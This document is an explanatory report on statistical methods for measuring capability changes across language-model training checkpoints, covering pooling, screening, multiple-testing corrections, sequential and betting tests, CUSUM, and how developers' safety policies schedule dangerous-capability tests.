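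Most of this improvement came from the small models. Averaging only their checkpoints raised agreement to 70.7%, compared with 69.5% when averaging only the large models' checkpoints. This is convenient for developers, since small models take little compute to test and the large model may not have been trained yet.

The gains on individual tasks were smaller and less regular. HellaSwag improved from 92.4% to 94.0%, but the mathematics and programming tasks in Heineman and colleagues' main table did not change. They write that averaging improved all but two tasks, yet the same table shows slight declines on five when they averaged both sizes of model. Averaging had less noise to remove in this comparison because they used bits-per-byte, which is much less noisy than right-or-wrong scoring.

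Averaging also improved extrapolation from small models to the score of a 13-billion-parameter model on 20 of 30 tasks. The prediction error fell from 7.5% to 3.9% on the school maths test GSM8K but rose from 7.7% to 8.9% on HumanEval. Averaging did not help on the other 10 tasks, which illustrates that checkpoint noise is only one reason such predictions fail.

Their other experiment is closer to the daily work of monitoring a run. They asked how well the ranking of partly trained models predicts the final ranking, which matters to a team that wants to stop the weaker runs early. In place of each model's latest score, they used an exponential moving average:

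new average = α × latest score + (1 − α) × previous average

Smoothing improved the predictions at almost every training step. The formula gives recent checkpoints more weight but never drops old ones. With α = 1/3, it reduces independent noise as much as a plain average of the last five checkpoints, and both lag by two checkpoints on average. But the formula requires a team to store only one number per test.

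### When pooling misleads

Pooling reduces only the errors that differ between checkpoints, so it doesn't reduce question noise when every checkpoint answers the same questions. If all 30 checkpoints in the example answer the same 100 questions, with a 50% pass rate and equal question noise and answer noise, the pooled level has a standard error of 3.6 points. A team that treated the 3,000 answers as independent would calculate 0.9 points. Using the same 500 questions for six checkpoints gives 1.7 points, so fewer, larger tests are better for estimating the pooled level.

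Shared questions are much less of a problem when measuring a change. In the pooled comparison of 20% with 25%, the standard error of the difference is 1.5 points if every checkpoint gets new questions. If every checkpoint gets the same 100 questions, the standard error is about 1.3 points when the checkpoints are as closely related as Wang's two runs, and 2.1 points when they differ as much as separately trained models.

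A team that wants to measure both the level and the change can rotate its questions. For example, it can divide a bank of 500 questions into five sets of 100 and give each checkpoint the next set in turn. Any five consecutive checkpoints then cover all 500 questions, and the team can compare one group of five with another question by question. However, neighbouring checkpoints never share questions. The sets may differ in difficulty by several points, so the curve can show a pattern that repeats every five checkpoints and is unrelated to training.

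Training noise at one checkpoint may also persist to the next, although Heineman and colleagues assumed that checkpoint scores were independent when they calculated how many checkpoints they needed to estimate the noise. If the noise at neighbouring checkpoints has a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further checkpoint, then averaging 30 checkpoints reduces training noise only about as much as averaging ten independent ones. With 100 answers per checkpoint and 1 point of training noise, the standard error rises only from 0.93 points to 0.97, because most of it comes from answer and question noise. With 5,000 answers per checkpoint, it rises from 0.22 to 0.34, so a team that pools large tests should choose checkpoints that are further apart.

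The most serious problem for safety decisions arises when the true score changes within the averaging window. If a checkpoint's true score has just jumped from 20% to 40%, the average over it and the four before it is 24%. That average is 6 points below an action level of 30%, although the newest checkpoint is 10 points above it. A gradual rise causes a smaller error of the same kind. If the score rises 1 point per checkpoint, a five-checkpoint average is 2 points below the current model's score.

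Fitting a straight line to the five scores and using its value at the newest checkpoint removes this lag, as long as the scores rise linearly. But the variance of the fitted value is 60% of a single checkpoint's variance, compared with 20% for the plain average.

The length of the window is therefore a compromise. Let s be the standard error of one checkpoint's score and b the true rise per checkpoint. A window of w checkpoints has a lag of about bw/2 and a standard error of s/√w, and the typical total error is smallest when:

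best w = (2s²/b²)^(1/3)

With 100 answers per checkpoint, s is 5 points. If the score rises by half a point per checkpoint, the best window is about six checkpoints, which reduces the typical error in the current level from 5 points to 2.4. If it rises by 5 points per checkpoint, the formula gives 1.3, so the team should use the latest score alone. But the team is trying to measure b, the rise per checkpoint, and a window that suits slow progress will blur a jump.

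### A cheap screen and a large test

A team can give every checkpoint a small screening test and run a large one only when the screen shows something unusual, so it doesn't have to commit its whole budget in advance.

Suppose the score has been steady at 20% long enough that the team knows this level well. The team screens each of the 30 checkpoints with 50 new questions. If a checkpoint answers at least 15 correctly, it gets another 500 questions, and the team announces a rise if it answers at least 118 of those correctly. When nothing has changed, each checkpoint has a 6% chance of getting the larger test, so a run needs about 1.8 of them on average. The expected total is therefore about 2,400 answers, less than the 3,000 in the earlier designs. However, about one run in ten would need more than three large tests and exceed 3,000 answers.

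The screen determines most of the miss rate:

| Correct answers needed to trigger | Unnecessary large tests in 30 checkpoints | Screen misses a checkpoint at 25% | Screen misses a checkpoint at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 of 50 | 5.6 | 51% | 1% |
| 15 of 50 | 1.8 | 75% | 5% |
| 17 of 50 | 0.4 | 90% | 16% |

The large test can't correct these misses, because it never takes place. It also adds some of its own. The chance of detecting a change at a given checkpoint is:

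chance of detection = chance that the screen triggers × chance that the large test confirms

The team has about a 95% chance of detecting a rise to 40% at the first checkpoint with a trigger of 15. For a rise to 25%, the chance is 25% × 78%, or about 20%.

A lasting change can be detected at more than one checkpoint, however. If the ability remains at 25%, each later checkpoint has another 20% chance of revealing it, and the chance of having detected it reaches about 83% after eight checkpoints. The two-stage design therefore finds this change about as fast as pooling, and it would have reported the rise to 40% almost immediately. An unchanged model passes the large test only 2.5% of the time, so the chance of a false alarm at any point in the run is only about 4.5%.

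These figures hold only if the large test uses new questions and is scored separately from the screen. A checkpoint that triggers the screen has often been lucky, and adding its screening score to the large test would carry that luck into the final result. The screens must also be independent. If all 30 use the same 50 questions, and none of those questions involves the ability that has changed, every screen will miss the change.

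For tasks that no checkpoint has ever solved, a single success is the sensible trigger for closer testing. Fifty attempts would still produce no successes about 36% of the time if the true success rate were 2%, and about 78% of the time if it were 0.5%. A screen for rare but dangerous successes therefore needs either many attempts or a more sensitive score, such as one that gives partial credit for completing stages of the task.

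### How often developers test

The original 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, required tests at every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months. Effective compute counts better training methods as extra computation, so tripling both the computation and the efficiency of the methods gives a ninefold rise.

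The calendar limit is needed because a few weeks of fine-tuning or a better set of tools can raise a model's scores with hardly any additional compute, which the compute limit would miss. The compute limit matters when training moves quickly, but it can still leave long gaps between tests. If a new model will use 16 times the effective compute of the last one, the fourfold rule calls for a test a quarter of the way through the run and another at the end, with three quarters of the training between them.

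Other developers chose different multiples. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a draft from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set a goal of testing after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. Both companies have since revised these documents.

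| Rise in effective compute between tests | Largest share of one run that could fall between two tests |
|---|---|
| Twofold | 50% |
| Fourfold | 75% |
| Sixfold | 83% |

Developers would not know about a jump in that gap until the next test. In the Pythia models that Baherwani and colleagues studied, jumps occurred between checkpoints only 1,000 steps apart, so a gap of this size could contain several. If the ability lasts, the next test can still detect it, but the developers will have been training, and perhaps using, a more capable model than they thought.

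Anthropic's 2023 policy tried to allow for this with a safety buffer. The tests were supposed to give warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach a dangerous ability, which is more than the fourfold increase between tests. An October 2024 review, recorded in the policy's history log (Anthropic, 2026), found that the tests in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer. The company's methods could not predict so far ahead with confidence, so it relied on rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. But a buffer fails if an ability appears suddenly. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed the possibility of sudden change with scale among the limitations of its misalignment assessment.

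According to the same review, Anthropic finished its latest tests three days after the three-month limit and said the extra time had allowed better elicitation (getting a model to show what it can do). Some tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. The company extended the limit to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its changelog that the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more comprehensive tests and better methods.

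In the budget model, elicitation is part of the fixed cost F, and a high F favours fewer, larger tests. A stronger reason to do elicitation properly, which the model leaves out, is that averaging ten hurried tests doesn't correct for weak elicitation.

Longer intervals also make ordinary progress easier to detect, because more of it accumulates between tests. Suppose a model's score rises steadily by 10 points every six months from a level near 50%, and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise from one test to the next, using the same questions each time. Testing every six months requires about 196 questions per test. Testing every three months requires about 785, because the rise to detect is only 5 points. Over a year, the model must answer about 3,140 questions instead of 392, so halving the interval multiplies the number of answers by eight. The team can avoid most of this increase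 by pooling the quarterly tests, but it then loses much of the early warning that more frequent testing was meant to provide.

A fixed time limit between tests allows more change between them when progress speeds up. In an example in Anthropic's current policy, effective compute normally rises ninefold in a year. At that rate, a fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months, so a six-month limit would require a test first. If the pace of progress doubles, effective compute rises 81-fold in a year, which means it quadruples in less than four months and grows ninefold in six.

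The version of the policy that took effect in July 2026 no longer sets a testing interval based on compute. It requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering Anthropic's released models and certain models it uses only internally, including any it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Each report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internally deployed model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

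These rules apply to deployed models. A checkpoint can gain an ability during training without triggering any of them, although Anthropic is free to test it. OpenAI also tests some checkpoints before training ends, as it did with its protein-binding test, but testing during one run doesn't commit a company to a schedule.

For deployed models, the longest delay in reporting is for gains that Anthropic doesn't judge significant. If a model is released just after one report's coverage date, that report comes out 30 days after the date, and the next follows six months later, the model could go about seven months without being covered. Significant gains should be analyzed sooner, but only if the tests have enough power to detect them. For internal models, the 30-day deadline starts when Anthropic determines that the risk has increased, not when the ability appears, so an underpowered test can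 delay the start by months without anyone breaking the rule.

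## How do repeated tests in one run change the error rates?

Each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose a model's ability doesn't change over 20 checkpoints, and its developers compare each one with a known level, using new questions every time and a 5% false-alarm rate. The chance of no false alarms in 20 tests is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance of at least one is 64%. If they run five separate benchmarks on every checkpoint, at least one false alarm is almost certain across the 100 tests.

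### Tests that share questions or a baseline

That calculation treats the tests as independent, which they rarely are within one training run. Developers often compare every new checkpoint with the same earlier one. If the earlier checkpoint scored low by chance, every later one looks better than it is. With 20 such comparisons and tests of equal size, the chance of at least one false alarm falls from 64% to 42%.

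The average number of false alarms is still one per run, however, because each test still has a 5% false alarm rate. The false alarms are concentrated in fewer runs. A run with any false alarms has 2.4 on average, compared with 1.6 if the tests are independent. Several checkpoints in a row that beat the same baseline are therefore weaker evidence of a real improvement than they seem.

Shared questions have the same effect when developers compare checkpoints with a fixed level, since an easy set of questions raises every score at once. If question noise makes up half of the variance, the chance of at least one false alarm is again 42%.

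*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models that answered the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs at the 5% level gave at least one false alarm 19% of the time. Six independent tests would do so 26% of the time. The simulated rate is lower because each model appears in three of the six comparisons, but it is still almost four times the intended 5%.

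### Bonferroni and the false discovery rate

The Bonferroni correction divides the false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each one has to be significant at 0.25% instead of 5%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5% however the tests depend on each other, but it makes real changes harder to detect. The table follows a test that had 80% power before the correction:

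| Number of tests | Threshold for each test | Power after correction | Questions needed to restore 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% | 1.0 times |
| 5 | 1% | 59% | 1.5 times |
| 20 | 0.25% | 41% | 1.9 times |
| 100 | 0.05% | 25% | 2.4 times |

Many comparisons have too little power even before any correction for repeated tests. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) examined 40 pairwise rankings from a public leaderboard. Eleven were based on too few questions to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power.

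The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when tests are correlated. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares eleven approaches, including several that resample the results to account for the correlation. In the example with one shared baseline and 20 comparisons, this could save only a few questions in relative terms, since a correction that used the exact correlation would need 1.8 times as many questions, compared with 1.9 times for Bonferroni.

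Mandujano Reyes also tested all 15 pairs of six real models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Five differences were significant without a correction and three with Bonferroni. The two that dropped out may still be real. One of the three survivors depended on the analysis, because a second reasonable method gave it a p-value of 0.0034 when the cut-off was 0.0033. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if nothing has changed.)

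A team that expects many real changes may care less about avoiding every false alarm than about keeping most of its findings correct. The false discovery rate is the average share of reported changes that are false. The usual way to control it is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which works as follows for M tests and a 5% rate:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05 × 1/M, the second smallest with 0.05 × 2/M, and so on.
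3. Find the last p-value that is at or below its cut-off, and report that change and all those before it.

Suppose the five smallest p-values from 20 tests are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. Without correction, the team would report five changes. With Bonferroni, the cut-off is 0.0025, so the team would report one. Benjamini-Hochberg compares the five p-values, in order, with cut-offs of 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075, 0.01 and 0.0125, so the team would report four.

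The advantage grows with the number of real effects. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) reports 166 tests, 77 of which survive this procedure. The largest surviving p-value is 0.0228, while Bonferroni would have required 0.0003. On average, no more than 5% of such findings should be false, or about four of the 77, but the procedure can't identify which ones. This guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively correlated in a particular way. According to the paper, that is plausible because its tests share questions and a starting checkpoint.

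### 4,848 tests and 32 findings

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) give a real example of running thousands of tests on two checkpoints. They trained models to predict whether they could solve a problem, then checked whether the training had changed which problems the models could solve. They used two models, two versions of the training, 490 maths problems and 722 coding problems, for a total of 4,848 comparisons. For each comparison, they drew 32 answers before training and 32 after, and tested whether the success rate had changed.

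At the 5% level, up to about 242 comparisons would look significant even if the training had changed nothing. Yang and colleagues applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction and found 32 significant changes, all in coding, and none among the 1,960 maths comparisons.

These tests had little power to detect a change on any single problem. With 32 findings among 4,848 tests, a p-value had to be about 0.0003 or lower to count as a finding. A rise from 8 to 24 successes in 32 attempts would meet that threshold, but a rise from 9 to 23 would not. Yang and colleagues therefore warn that an unflagged problem may still have changed.

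To find out whether the set of solvable problems had shifted overall, they pooled the problems and made one estimate for each combination of model, training and subject. They called a problem solvable if at least one of five attempts succeeded. On average, this label changed for 4.5% of problems after training, while two rounds of attempts by an unchanged model would be expected to disagree on 5.4%. Each estimate's confidence interval ruled out changes beyond this expected level on more than about 2% to 3% of problems. Thousands of separate tests could not have given such a precise answer about the whole set.

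### Reporting the best of many checkpoints

Picking the highest of many scores causes a related error, even if nobody runs a significance test. The top score usually belongs to a checkpoint that was lucky. If all the checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the top score is too high by the following amounts on average:

| Number of checkpoints | Standard error of 6 points | Standard error of 2 points |
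|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.0 points | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 9.2 points | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 11.2 points | 3.7 points |
| 50 | 13.5 points | 4.5 points |

A test with about 70 tasks has a 6-point standard error at a 50% pass rate. If all checkpoints are tested on the same questions and half of the variance comes from the choice of questions, the bias with 20 checkpoints falls from 11 points to 8, because that half of the variance shifts every checkpoint's score equally.

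Real checkpoints differ in ability, so the best score is partly deserved. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for separating the two parts:

average overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between checkpoints, and κ is the average maximum of as many draws from a standard normal distribution as there are checkpoints (1.87 for 20). Suppose the true scores of 20 checkpoints have a standard deviation of 3 points and each measurement has a standard error of 6. On average, the checkpoint with the highest measured score will appear 12.5 points better than the average checkpoint, but only 2.5 points of that lead will be real.

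The same paper shows that the problem can arise with a single candidate. Suppose an update makes a model 3 points worse and the measured change has a standard error of 3 points. A team that accepts any update with a positive measured change will accept this one 16% of the time. When it does, the measured gain will average 1.6 points.

On large benchmarks the bias is smaller but can still matter. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates that luck inflated one leaderboard score by 0.9 points and corrects it to 78.3%. Keeping the questions private doesn't reduce this bias, because the inflation comes from sampling noise, not from models having seen the answers.

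For a danger threshold, this bias leads to excess caution. If 20 checkpoints all have a true score of 30% and the action level is 40%, a 6-point standard error gives a 62% chance that at least one measured score reaches that level. The developers would then apply protections that the model's ability didn't yet require. When developers choose a model to release, the same bias leads them to promise better performance than users will get, and the chosen checkpoint may be no better than its neighbours.

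The error is no longer on the cautious side if the team releases the checkpoint with the lowest score on a test of dangerous capabilities, because that score will be about 11 points too low on average. Using the best earlier score as the baseline for new checkpoints is also risky. A checkpoint that is truly 10 points better than 20 equally capable predecessors would fail to beat their best score more than half the time.

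A team can avoid reporting an inflated score by choosing the checkpoint on one set of questions and testing it on another. *PragReST* (2026) saved a checkpoint at every step of reinforcement learning, picked the one with the highest score on a separate selection set, and reported results on four other benchmarks. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) used 64 prompts for selection and 64 others for testing. Even with separate sets, the team may still pick a checkpoint that was merely lucky on the selection set.

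### Looking at the results before a test is finished

Repeated testing can also happen within one checkpoint. Suppose a team checks the result after every 20% of the questions and stops as soon as the difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If nothing has changed, the team will still report a change about 14% of the time instead of 5%.

Group sequential tests, which are common in clinical trials, allow a fixed number of looks and use a stricter threshold. Pocock's version uses the same threshold at every look. For five looks, it is 2.41 standard errors, which brings the overall false-alarm rate back to 5%.

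The paired test described earlier needs 785 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change. With five looks at the data, the team has to be prepared to use about 965. On average, the team will use about 630 if the change is real and about 940 if nothing has changed, since most tests will then run to the end. Early stopping therefore saves the most when changes are large or common.

Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, applied this method to the results of 206 models that answer questions about images. When they stopped as soon as the confidence interval was within ±2.5 points, they used 20% of the benchmark's roughly 14,400 questions. Stopping at ±2 points took about 30%, and stopping at ±1.5 points took about half.

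Most of the 80% saving comes from accepting a wider interval, and a team could have saved a similar amount by calculating a smaller fixed test size in advance. The sequential method helps more when the required size depends on an unknown gap between models. Among pairs of strong models, Arviv and colleagues usually saved at least 60% of the questions when the gap was larger than 2 points, but typically needed the whole benchmark when it was smaller than 1.2 points. A fixed sample of 1,200 questions separated 55% of the pairs, while the sequential test separated 76% because it could continue to the end of the benchmark when necessary.

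They also describe stopping once a score is clearly above or below a threshold. When they dropped models clearly below 60 points and measured the rest to within ±2, evaluating the whole leaderboard took 30% of the full budget, compared with 50% without the threshold. They left out the correction for comparing many pairs of models, so a team that used the method on many checkpoints would have to add one.

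### Testing by betting

Group sequential tests require the team to fix the number of looks in advance. A betting test lets it look after every question and stop whenever it likes. The team starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets against the claim that the new checkpoint is no better than the old one. It draws questions at random, and only those that exactly one checkpoint gets right affect the wealth:

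new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ) if only the new checkpoint is right

new wealth = old wealth × (1 − λ) if only the old checkpoint is right

The bet λ is between 0 and 1, and the team must choose it before seeing the result. With λ = 0.2, a question that only the new checkpoint gets right raises the wealth from 1 to 1.2. A second such question raises it to 1.44. If only the old checkpoint gets the next question right, the wealth falls to 1.15.

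If the checkpoints are equally good, each outcome is equally likely. The multipliers 1.2 and 0.8 average 1, so the bets are fair and the expected wealth stays at 1. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (van Meer and Koning, 2025) explains the resulting bound with a gambler who makes fair bets and has at most a 50% chance of ever doubling the money. In general, the chance of ever reaching a wealth of 1/α is at most α (Ville's inequality). A team that reports an improvement only when its wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however often it checks the results.

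The wealth is an e-value, a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if nothing has changed. Teams can multiply e-values if the tests are independent and average them even if they aren't, which is convenient when benchmarks share questions.

Being able to stop at any time reduces power. In an earlier example, 60 questions were answered correctly by the new checkpoint alone and 40 by the old one alone, which was just significant in a fixed-size test. The betting test ends with a wealth of 7.5, far short of the required 20, even with the best constant bet for a 60–40 split, 0.2. If the same split continued, the team would need about 150 questions that only one checkpoint got right, instead of 100. Kotawala found that switching to tests of this general kind roughly doubled the threshold but left only one more pair of models on MMLU-Pro unresolved.

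A related method produces confidence intervals that remain valid no matter how often the team checks the results. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, combined this method with earlier models' results to choose informative questions, but found that choosing questions at random sometimes worked better. If certain questions are rarely chosen, each answer to them carries a large weight, so the team must keep its bets small to limit the loss from any single answer.

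### Improved, worsened or unchanged?

When a test finds no significant change, the team doesn't know whether the model stayed the same or the test was too small. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, introduced a betting method called SOLD that can distinguish these cases. The team first chooses a tolerance, such as 5 points. SOLD then runs four betting tests on the same answers, each against one of these claims:

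- the gain is at most 5 points
- the loss is at most 5 points
- the gain is at least 5 points
- the loss is at least 5 points

Rejecting the first claim means the update improved the model by more than the tolerance, and rejecting the second means it made the model worse by more than the tolerance. Rejecting both the third and the fourth means any change is within the tolerance. To reject its claim, each test needs a wealth of 2/α, or 40 for a 5% error rate. Whatever the true change is, a wrong decision requires rejecting one of two true claims, so the chance of any wrong decision is at most 5%.

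SOLD is designed for tests where human grading is the main expense. Both versions answer every prompt, and a language model acting as judge predicts which answers are correct. Humans then grade one prompt at a time, and each grade corrects the judge's estimate:

estimated change = judge's average prediction + (human result − judge's prediction for this prompt) / r

Here r is how often SOLD picks the prompt, relative to picking at random. Sampling methods usually concentrate on prompts where the judge is unsure. But if r is tiny for a prompt where the judge is confident, one human result far below the prediction would make the estimate extremely negative, and the bets would have to stay small to limit the loss. SOLD therefore sets a minimum r for each prompt, which is higher when the human result could fall further below the prediction.

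On four updates of real models tested on MMLU-Pro, with Claude Opus 5.5 as judge, random sampling without the judge needed 5.4 times as many human grades as SOLD. Random sampling with the judge needed 1.36 times as many. Most of the saving therefore came from the judge, and a smaller part came from the choice of prompts. The usual method of minimizing variance needed 9.5 times as many grades as SOLD.

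SOLD reduces grading, but the models still have to be run, so it helps little with agent tests that a program grades. Its guarantee also covers only the prompts in the pool and the answers the models gave. On a 500-question test, random variation in the prompts and answers leaves a standard error of about 2.2 points in the measured change, even if humans grade every answer. SOLD could therefore correctly find that the new version did better on this test even when the two versions' true scores are the same.

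For a long series of updates, Zhou, Xie and Liu suggest two procedures that use e-values to control the false discovery rate. The first works on a complete set of results, even if they depend on each other, and the second handles updates as they arrive. The first requires strong evidence. With 20 tests and a 5% false discovery rate, a single finding needs an e-value of at least 400, while five findings need at least 80 each.

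### A running sum across checkpoints

A small lasting change may never produce a significant score at any one checkpoint. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence across checkpoints instead. Suppose the score has been steady at 20%, each test has 100 new questions (a standard error of 4 points), and the team wants to detect a rise to 24%. The algorithm is:

1. Start with a running sum of 0.
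2. After each test, add the score minus 22, the midpoint between 20 and 24.
3. If the sum is negative, reset it to 0.
4. If it reaches 16, raise an alarm. Otherwise, wait for the next checkpoint and return to step 2.

If the scores are 21, 18, 24, 25, 23, 27, 24 and 26, the running sum goes 0, 0, 2, 5, 6, 11, 13 and 17, which triggers the alarm. None of these scores is significantly above 20% on its own. Resetting the sum to zero prevents a long run of low scores from building up a negative sum that would hide a later rise. The team also doesn't have to choose how many checkpoints to average.

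In the general version, each observation adds the logarithm of the ratio of its likelihood after the change to its likelihood before. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies this version to the steps of a model's reasoning.

Raising the alarm level makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones. For a standard error of 4 points, the approximate averages are:

| Alarm level | Checkpoints between false alarms | Checkpoints to detect a rise to 24% | Checkpoints to detect a rise to 28% |
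|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 120 | 6.4 | 2.6 |
| 16 | 340 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 930 | 10.4 | 4.0 |

With a CUSUM alarm level of 16, a run of 30 checkpoints has about an 8% chance of a false alarm. A rule that used only the latest score, with the same average time between false alarms, would take about 25 checkpoints to detect the rise to 24%. But it would almost always detect a jump to 40% at the first checkpoint, where CUSUM would miss it about a third of the time. A team can run both rules together and accept slightly more false alarms.

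*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) notes that for a given rate of false alarms, there is a minimum delay that no detector can beat. CUSUM approaches this minimum when false alarms are very rare, but only if the distributions of scores before and after the change are specified correctly. In the paper's task, detecting when a model starts to make things up, a CUSUM based on a poorly fitting normal distribution took 41 tokens, far more than the minimum.

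The hardest CUSUM requirement to meet in a training run is a known, steady baseline. If the team measured the 20% baseline on 400 questions, its standard error is 2 points. If the true level is 22%, the average time between false alarms falls from about 340 checkpoints to 27. CUSUM will also soon raise an alarm about ordinary progress if the model is steadily improving. To detect a sudden change, the team has to add up each score's difference from a forecast, and any error in the forecast accumulates too.

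The team doesn't need to know the exact distribution of the scores if it uses the method in *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022), which combines running sums with betting tests. In one version, the team adds 1 to the running total before each checkpoint, as if placing a new bet that the change begins there, and then multiplies the total by the checkpoint's e-value. It raises an alarm when the total reaches A. False alarms are then at least A checkpoints apart on average, and *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) proves that the chance of a false alarm within m checkpoints is at most m/A. To limit that chance to 5% over 30 checkpoints, the team sets A to 600.

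*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) also applies CUSUM, but to a language model's checkpoints after the run ended. It uses 1,000 sentence pairs for each grammatical pattern to find when the model's preference for grammatical sentences shifted. This is easier than detecting a shift during the run, because the scores on both sides of it are already available.

### Choosing the error rates

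The usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power suit a danger test only if a miss isn't much more costly than a false alarm. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a checkpoint has a dangerous capability, which would raise its score by 2.5 standard errors (10 points if the standard error is 4). The alarm threshold with the lowest expected cost then depends on how much worse a miss is:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best false-alarm rate | Chance of missing the capability |
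|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 47% |
| 10 | 7% | 16% |
| 100 | 28% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.2% |

In this example, a 5% false-alarm rate is the best choice only if a miss is about seven times as bad as a false alarm. For a capability that could contribute to many deaths, that ratio seems far too low. So teams also shouldn't automatically apply a Bonferroni correction to danger tests. With 20 tests, it cuts the chance of detection from 80% to 41% to prevent what may be the much less harmful mistake.

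However, a team that gets too many false alarms may start to dismiss real ones. At the 28% rate, about five alarms in six would be false. If this led the team to dismiss one real alarm in five, it would act on only 78% of dangerous checkpoints. At the 7% rate, it would act on 84% if it took every alarm seriously. Frequent false alarms also take up time that people could spend improving the tests, and they give managers a reason to raise the threshold later.

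A team can tolerate many false alarms if each one only leads to a larger test, as in two-stage screening, but it needs stronger evidence, or at least a quick way to check the alarm, before stopping a training run. It can sensibly use a lenient threshold for further testing and a stricter one for disruptive actions that it can safely postpone.

Stopping rules can make the same distinction. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from AISI that stops testing once an estimate is precise enough, much as Fluid Benchmarking does. In nine trials, it cut the planned attempts by 57% to 97%. Such a rule could stop before a rare success appears, so when the measured success rate is below 1%, the tool treats the interval as five times wider than it is.

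A simplified calculation assumes that attempts are independent, that all success rates are equally likely at the start, and that the rule requires a 97% interval narrower than 5 points. If every attempt fails, testing stops after about 80 attempts, so a model with a true success rate of 1% would go undetected 44% of the time. With the safeguard, testing continues for about 420 attempts, and the chance of missing the model's success rate falls to 1.5%. The nine trials didn't test the safeguard, because their lowest success rate was about 5%, but Pilditch examined it separately.

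Developers should set the rules for retesting and for correcting for multiple tests before the results arrive, since these rules can weaken a danger test without changing the test itself. If a dangerous checkpoint has an 80% chance of triggering an alarm and the team retests after each alarm, up to three tests in all, the checkpoint has a 49% chance of passing at least once. Adding irrelevant tests can also make an alarm less likely if the team corrects for the number of tests. With Bonferroni, adding 19 tests of unrelated abilities lowers the danger test's cut-off from 5% to 0.25%. With Benjamini-Hochberg, the cut-off depends on the other results, ranging from 5% if all 19 show clear changes to 0.25% if none do.
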